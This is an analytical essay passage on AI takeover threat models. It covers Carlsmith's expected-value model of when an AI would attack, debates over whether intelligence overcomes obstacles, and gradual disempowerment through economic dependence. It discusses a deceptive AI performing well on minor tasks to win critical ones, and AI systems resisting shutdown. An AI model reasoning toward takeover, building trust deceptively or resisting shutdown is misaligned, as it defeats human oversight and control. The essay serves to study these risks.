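Suppose the AI values a successful takeover (W) at 100, a failed one (L) at 0 and not attacking (B) at 60. It will attack only if its chance of success is better than 60 per cent. If L is −50, because people would build a new AI to undo its work, it needs a chance of over 73 per cent. W should also account for anything the AI would dislike doing to take over. An AI with a strong aversion to lying would value a takeover less if it had to lie for three years to achieve it.

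Carlsmith's main point is that the classic arguments, including Bostrom's, mostly assume that takeover would be very easy and that an AI could do it in many ways. If so, the details hardly matter, because almost any ambition would be enough to make an AI try when it is almost certain to succeed. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that has made all the paperclips it was asked for but keeps seizing resources to check its count. This makes sense only if taking over involves almost no effort or risk for the AI.

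The number of available routes matters too. Suppose developers give an AI inhibitions that have a 90 per cent chance of blocking each route, independently of the others. With three routes, the chance that at least one stays open is 27 per cent. With twenty, it is 88 per cent. So training that works fairly well might restrain an AI with few options but be almost useless for one with many.

Later systems may be powerful enough for the classic argument to apply, so Carlsmith doesn't conclude that we are safe. Earlier systems probably won't be that powerful, and their choices will depend on how people treat them and what they stand to lose. He thinks people could use these earlier systems to improve security and find ways to control their successors. He is also more hopeful about preventing a takeover by a single AI than one by several AIs with different goals that manage to cooperate.

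### Can enough intelligence overcome anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will get into a position to take over. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They think it will spread most slowly where mistakes would do the most harm, because organisations will want to see an AI do well at less important work before they trust it with anything critical. They also argue that people can limit an AI's power even if it is very capable.

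Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the two have looked only at the most cautious organisations. In July 2025, after an update, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company took it down briefly, and people were soon asking it factual questions again. Answering factual questions has much lower stakes than aiming missiles, so this doesn't refute the claim about critical tasks. A better objection is that a deceptive AI would do well in less important work in order to be given important work, so Narayanan and Kapoor's trial period would catch it less easily than an unreliable AI.

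They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiment in which an AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers counts slightly against this, but the people in it were giving away pence, and persuading an engineer to hand over a power station would be much harder.

Some critics complain more generally that people who argue that AI could take over answer every objection, such as the need for chips or the failure of past predictions of doom, by saying that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a way round the problem. If they can assume whatever abilities their argument needs, no evidence about present systems or past technologies can count against it. The critics add that historians still disagree about the causes of events for which they have full archives, so we should be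 very unsure about predictions that rest only on reasoning.

Yudkowsky has long answered this kind of complaint with an analogy to chess. An amateur playing the best chess program can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the program. But he can be almost certain he will lose. Similarly, we might have good reason to think a far more intelligent AI would defeat us without being able to say how.

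The reply shows that a prediction can be reasonable without a detailed story, but it does less to show that this one is. We know the program will win because it has won thousands of games from an equal start. We have no record of AI systems taking over countries, and an AI would start with far fewer resources than humans have. Past technologies aren't a good guide either. Electricity can't make plans, so its history tells us very little about a machine that can.

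The dispute is easier to work through one obstacle at a time. Greater intelligence would probably help a lot with finding a software flaw or a bribable official, because the difficulty lies in knowing where to look. It would do much less to shorten the months it takes to build a factory. *AI 2027* also seems to treat an appeal to intelligence as insufficient. It says that much of the project's value would have been lost if it had said only that the AI would find a way to win. It gives dates and numbers of robots, so a reader who doubts the story can say which part is too fast.

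## Could machines become dominant without a war?

AIs could become dominant without seizing anything if people asked them to run things such as power stations. Butler expected machines to gain supremacy in roughly this way, through people's growing dependence on them. Competence could then decide which side became dominant without a fight, because each job would go to whoever did it best.

### From better decisions to lost control

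AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out the reasoning in five steps:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give most decisions to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to take other decisions too, because they will be good at manipulating situations.
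4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. A future that humans don't control will be bad by human values.

An AI can be better in this sense because it is cheaper or faster, even if its decisions are no wiser. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, writes in a Modern War Institute article that as armies use AI to decide faster than their enemies, commanders have less time to follow the system's reasoning, and inexperienced ones may just accept its answer.

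The argument works without the third step. If people willingly hand over most decisions, AI systems don't have to manipulate anyone to get them.

The fourth step is more doubtful. AI Impacts itself points out that people don't usually lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at something. A driver who follows a satnav to her sister's house may let it choose forty turnings, but she chose the destination, so counting decisions doesn't tell us how much control she has.

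*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a better test. People have permanently lost power only if they have no meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and no realistic way to regain it. By this test, the driver is still in control, since she can turn off the satnav and find her own way. She might not be if she had never learned to read a map and the council had taken down the road signs.

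She can also see whether she has arrived at her sister's house. AI Impacts quotes an analogy from Ajeya Cotra in which checking the result is much harder. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Many adults apply, and he can't tell from interviews or references which of them would look after his interests. Owning the company does him little good if he hires the wrong person and never finds out.

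### Why governments and companies need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society even if no AI ever tried to seize power. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence by voluntarily handing over work and decisions to AI, in many separate steps.

People influence governments, companies and culture partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers, so both have to keep enough people willing to take part.

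Even dictators need people to obey them. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government. The special forces they ordered to storm the Russian parliament refused, where robot soldiers would probably have obeyed, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Culture has depended on people too. A song or a religion lasts only if people pass it on, so it has to offer them something, though many harmful beliefs have spread this way. If AI systems wrote most songs, articles and arguments and chose which ones people saw, culture could change in ways that suited people less.

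Machines could become dominant without anyone wanting them to. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hypothetical head of a hammer company who has known the workers' families for years and doesn't want to replace them with robots. But a competitor buys the robots, and most customers want the cheapest hammers, so the company has to buy robots too or go out of business.

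### A state that lives on AI companies

Suppose a country's economy comes to depend on a few AI companies, and its government's revenue changes like this (the numbers are invented):

| Source of every 100 of revenue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on people's wages and spending | 85 | 20 |
| Taxes on AI companies | 5 | 75 |
| Other | 10 | 5 |

Before the change, a general strike would cut off most of the government's income. Afterwards, a strike would hardly matter, because few people have jobs and most of the 20 is sales tax on benefits that the government pays out. But if the AI companies threatened to move abroad, the government could lose three-quarters of its income.

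The government would also have less reason to invest in people. Training a nurse might cost 100,000 and bring in 300,000 in taxes over her career. If robots did the nursing, the training would bring in almost nothing, though the government might still pay for it because voters wanted it to.

The country could keep holding elections. But a party that wanted to restrict the AI companies would have to say which benefits it would cut, and people who live on those benefits might vote for the other party.

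Kulveit told CBS News that states need citizens because "we pay taxes and we fight for the states". He compares a state run mostly by AI to oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper that supports taxing AI use, makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in government. Those two countries may be a better guide than Venezuela to life in a rich automated state.

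Norway also earns a great deal from oil, yet it is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, so strong institutions may survive a change in where the government gets its money. But Norwegians kept working and paying tax, which people in a fully automated economy might not.

When people lose influence in one area, it can be harder for them to regain it in another. AI companies with most of the money can spend more on lobbying. A government that depends on their taxes will be slow to regulate what their systems show people. And people who get their news, advice and company from AI systems may come to oppose limits on them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that we can count on one institution to repair the others. For example, voters might want the government to control the economy just when the government had become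 most dependent on it.

### What happened to farm horses

The fall in the number of American farm horses and mules, from about 26 million to about 3 million, took roughly forty years. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reported the numbers of animals from 1920 to 1958, which give these rates of decline:

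| Period | Fall in horses and mules | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–40 | 44% | about 570,000 |
| 1940–50 | 46% | about 670,000 |
| 1950–58 | 57% | about 550,000 |

Farms lost roughly the same number of animals each year, and the decline only looks as if it sped up because the total was shrinking. In 1930, there were still 19 million, and someone might easily have thought most of them had a secure future.

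Farmers switched because tractors worked faster and could halve the cost of some jobs. Horses and mules lasted longest on small farms whose owners couldn't afford a tractor. By 1956, most farms that still worked their animals did so for less than ten days a year.

Machines replaced horses without a war. In 1940, the number of horses fell by 314,000, but federally inspected plants slaughtered only about 19,000 for animal food. Farmers were presumably letting old horses die and breeding fewer new ones. By 1956, the number slaughtered was nearly half the year's decline, and most of the meat was fed to dogs and cats.

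This history is good evidence that a population can shrink quickly when nobody needs its work. It is weaker evidence about losing control, because horses never had any. Farmers were in charge before and after they bought tractors. In the human case, company owners and government leaders would be in the farmers' position at first, and AI systems might take their place later.

People also own property, vote and write the laws, and they have children for reasons other than farm work. If the horses had owned the farms, they could have bought the tractors and stopped working. They would then have needed to stop anyone from taking the farms.

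### How much have people handed over?

So far, people seem to have handed work over to AI mainly in a few fields. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) calls AI's economic effects "disappointing" outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. It says this is probably because companies take time to adopt a new technology and reorganise around it.

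AI companies want to go further and automate AI research. OpenAI has announced that it aims to build an AI system that can do the work of a research intern. A company that used one could still decide what to study and could go back to relying on human researchers, but going back may get harder with time. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people lose skills they no longer practise, so there may be nobody left who can fix the systems when something goes wrong.

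Job losses are difficult to interpret. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reports that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025, with AI cited as a main reason in over half of cases. Some of those companies may have blamed AI rather than admit that they had hired too many people.

Employment figures could also miss some of the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. Suppose an insurance clerk approves 400 claims a day that an AI has already assessed. She still has a job and signs every form, but the AI may have made nearly all the decisions.

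### Would anyone notice?

RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure this kind of change in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* by looking at which groups can settle a decision. A coalition is decisive if its members can get their way whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

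Take a committee of five that decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten. If AI systems replace the human members one at a time, the coalitions change like this:

| AI members | Only humans | Mixed | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Each change replaces one member, and none looks dramatic. But once two members are AI systems, the three remaining humans can make a decision without AI votes only if they all agree. Once three members are AI systems, they can make a decision without any human votes if they vote together.

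An AI can also gain influence without having a vote. If it narrows a list of fifty options to the three that a committee sees, the members may never find out what it left out. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. The other two mechanisms in their model are removing people from decisions and giving AI systems a place in them.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would fit that description too, so it matters who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are. The method is easiest to apply where decisions follow written rules, as on a committee, and harder in a market, where thousands of buyers and sellers jointly determine a price.

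In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations. A falling rate could mean either that people had stopped thinking or that the recommendations had improved.

Growth figures could be misleading as well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an economy in which AI systems divert some of the output to purposes of their own:

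growth in capital = output − human consumption − resources AI diverts − wear and tear

Suppose output doubles from 100 to 200 while the resources that AI systems divert rise from 5 to 120. The economy appears to be booming, but the amount left for people and upkeep falls from 95 to 80. That fall would be easier to spot in figures for household consumption than in those for total output.

### Ownership, good advice and regulation

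People could protect themselves by owning the machines. Growiec and colleagues expect that once AI can do all essential work, nearly all income will go to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. They therefore favour either giving everyone a share of that capital, which they couldn't sell, or taxing the capital and dividing the money equally.

Their analysis of these policies assumes that people keep control of AI. They also consider a future in which AI systems keep and invest their own earnings while respecting human property. If AI systems started with 1 per cent of all capital, and their capital grew by 20 per cent a year while people's grew by 3 per cent, they would own half of all capital after about 30 years and 99 per cent after about 60. People would then have nearly six times as much capital as they started with, but they would be bidding for land and energy against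 AI systems with about a hundred times more. Competitive exclusion follows the same arithmetic, but here property rights are respected. So ownership protects people much better if they also own what the AI systems earn.

People would have votes as well as property. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company through which AI agents could act, accepts that such companies might accumulate resources but argues that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true, but people in the state that lived on AI revenue also had votes and had a reason not to use them against the AI companies.

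An AI that really wanted what its user wanted might help by warning her that she was giving up too much, but competition could still push her to go ahead. If the head of the hammer company asked such an adviser whether to buy the robots, it might honestly tell her that she would hate a world in which every company bought them, and that hers would go bankrupt if she didn't. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that people could lose power even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking it.

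*The AI Layoff Trap* models a similar problem. When a company replaces its workers, they have less to spend, and every company in the industry loses some sales. Suppose there are ten companies. Each saves 10 by automating but reduces the industry's sales by 15, a loss that all ten share equally. A company that automates loses only 1.5 of those sales itself, so it gains 8.5 whatever the others do. If all ten automate, however, each saves 10 and loses 15. They would all do better to hold back, but a voluntary agreement wouldn't last, because each would gain by breaking it. (The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their income on the industry's products. If they spent some, the losses would be smaller.)

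A law could succeed where a voluntary agreement would fail. In this example, a tax of 9 on each company that automated would be enough to stop them. In 1833, the British Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, so an owner who disliked employing them no longer had to worry that a competitor would. Good AI advisers could help people design such laws and see who was avoiding them.

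Laws are much harder to make between countries. A country that taxed automation might lose factories to one that didn't, and an army that kept people in charge of every decision might react more slowly than its enemy's. Governments would need treaties and ways to check that other countries were keeping them. They would also have to want these treaties, which is more likely while they still depend on their citizens.

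### Could a slow loss end in violence?

People might resist losing their influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, depict a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He says they include feedback that worsens the loss of influence but none that slows it. He expects movements for and against AI, and thinks that the expectation of extremely capable AI could cause a sudden upheaval before anyone has built it.

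This is a good criticism of the idea that disempowerment would be smooth, though Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely a backlash is to succeed. Opponents of AI might win an election and pass strict laws, or burn down data centres. In 1812, the British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, textile workers who were smashing machines. It depended on those soldiers to obey orders to act against other working people. Robot police would remove that dependence and make repression easier. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) mentions a model in which automation and repression reinforce each other.

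The timing of a revolt would matter a great deal. Early on, people would have a good chance of winning but little to complain about. Later, they would have much more to win back but little chance of doing so. Suppose a revolt costs 20, whether it succeeds or fails:

| Stage | Chance of success | What people would win back | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| Middle | 50% | 50 | 25 |
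| Late | 10% | 90 | 9 |

With these invented numbers, a revolt would do people more good than harm only in the middle stage. The logic is similar to that of a preventive war, in which a declining side attacks before it becomes too weak. If people didn't realise what was happening until the late stage, they might never fight at all.

A revolt in the middle stage would probably divide people, as the war in *Erewhon* did. Some would own shares in AI companies or live on benefits funded by those companies' taxes, and others would be fond of their AI companions. The AI systems might keep working for whoever owned them.

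AI systems with goals of their own might resist being shut down, which would make the conflict more like a war between humans and machines. Growiec and colleagues also think that human and AI economies sharing a finite planet could come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that AI systems might then stop respecting human property.

Winning a revolt might not be enough to restore human control. If AI systems ran the water supply, the hospitals and the food deliveries, and nobody remembered how to run these services without AI, people who captured the data centres would have to leave the machines running.
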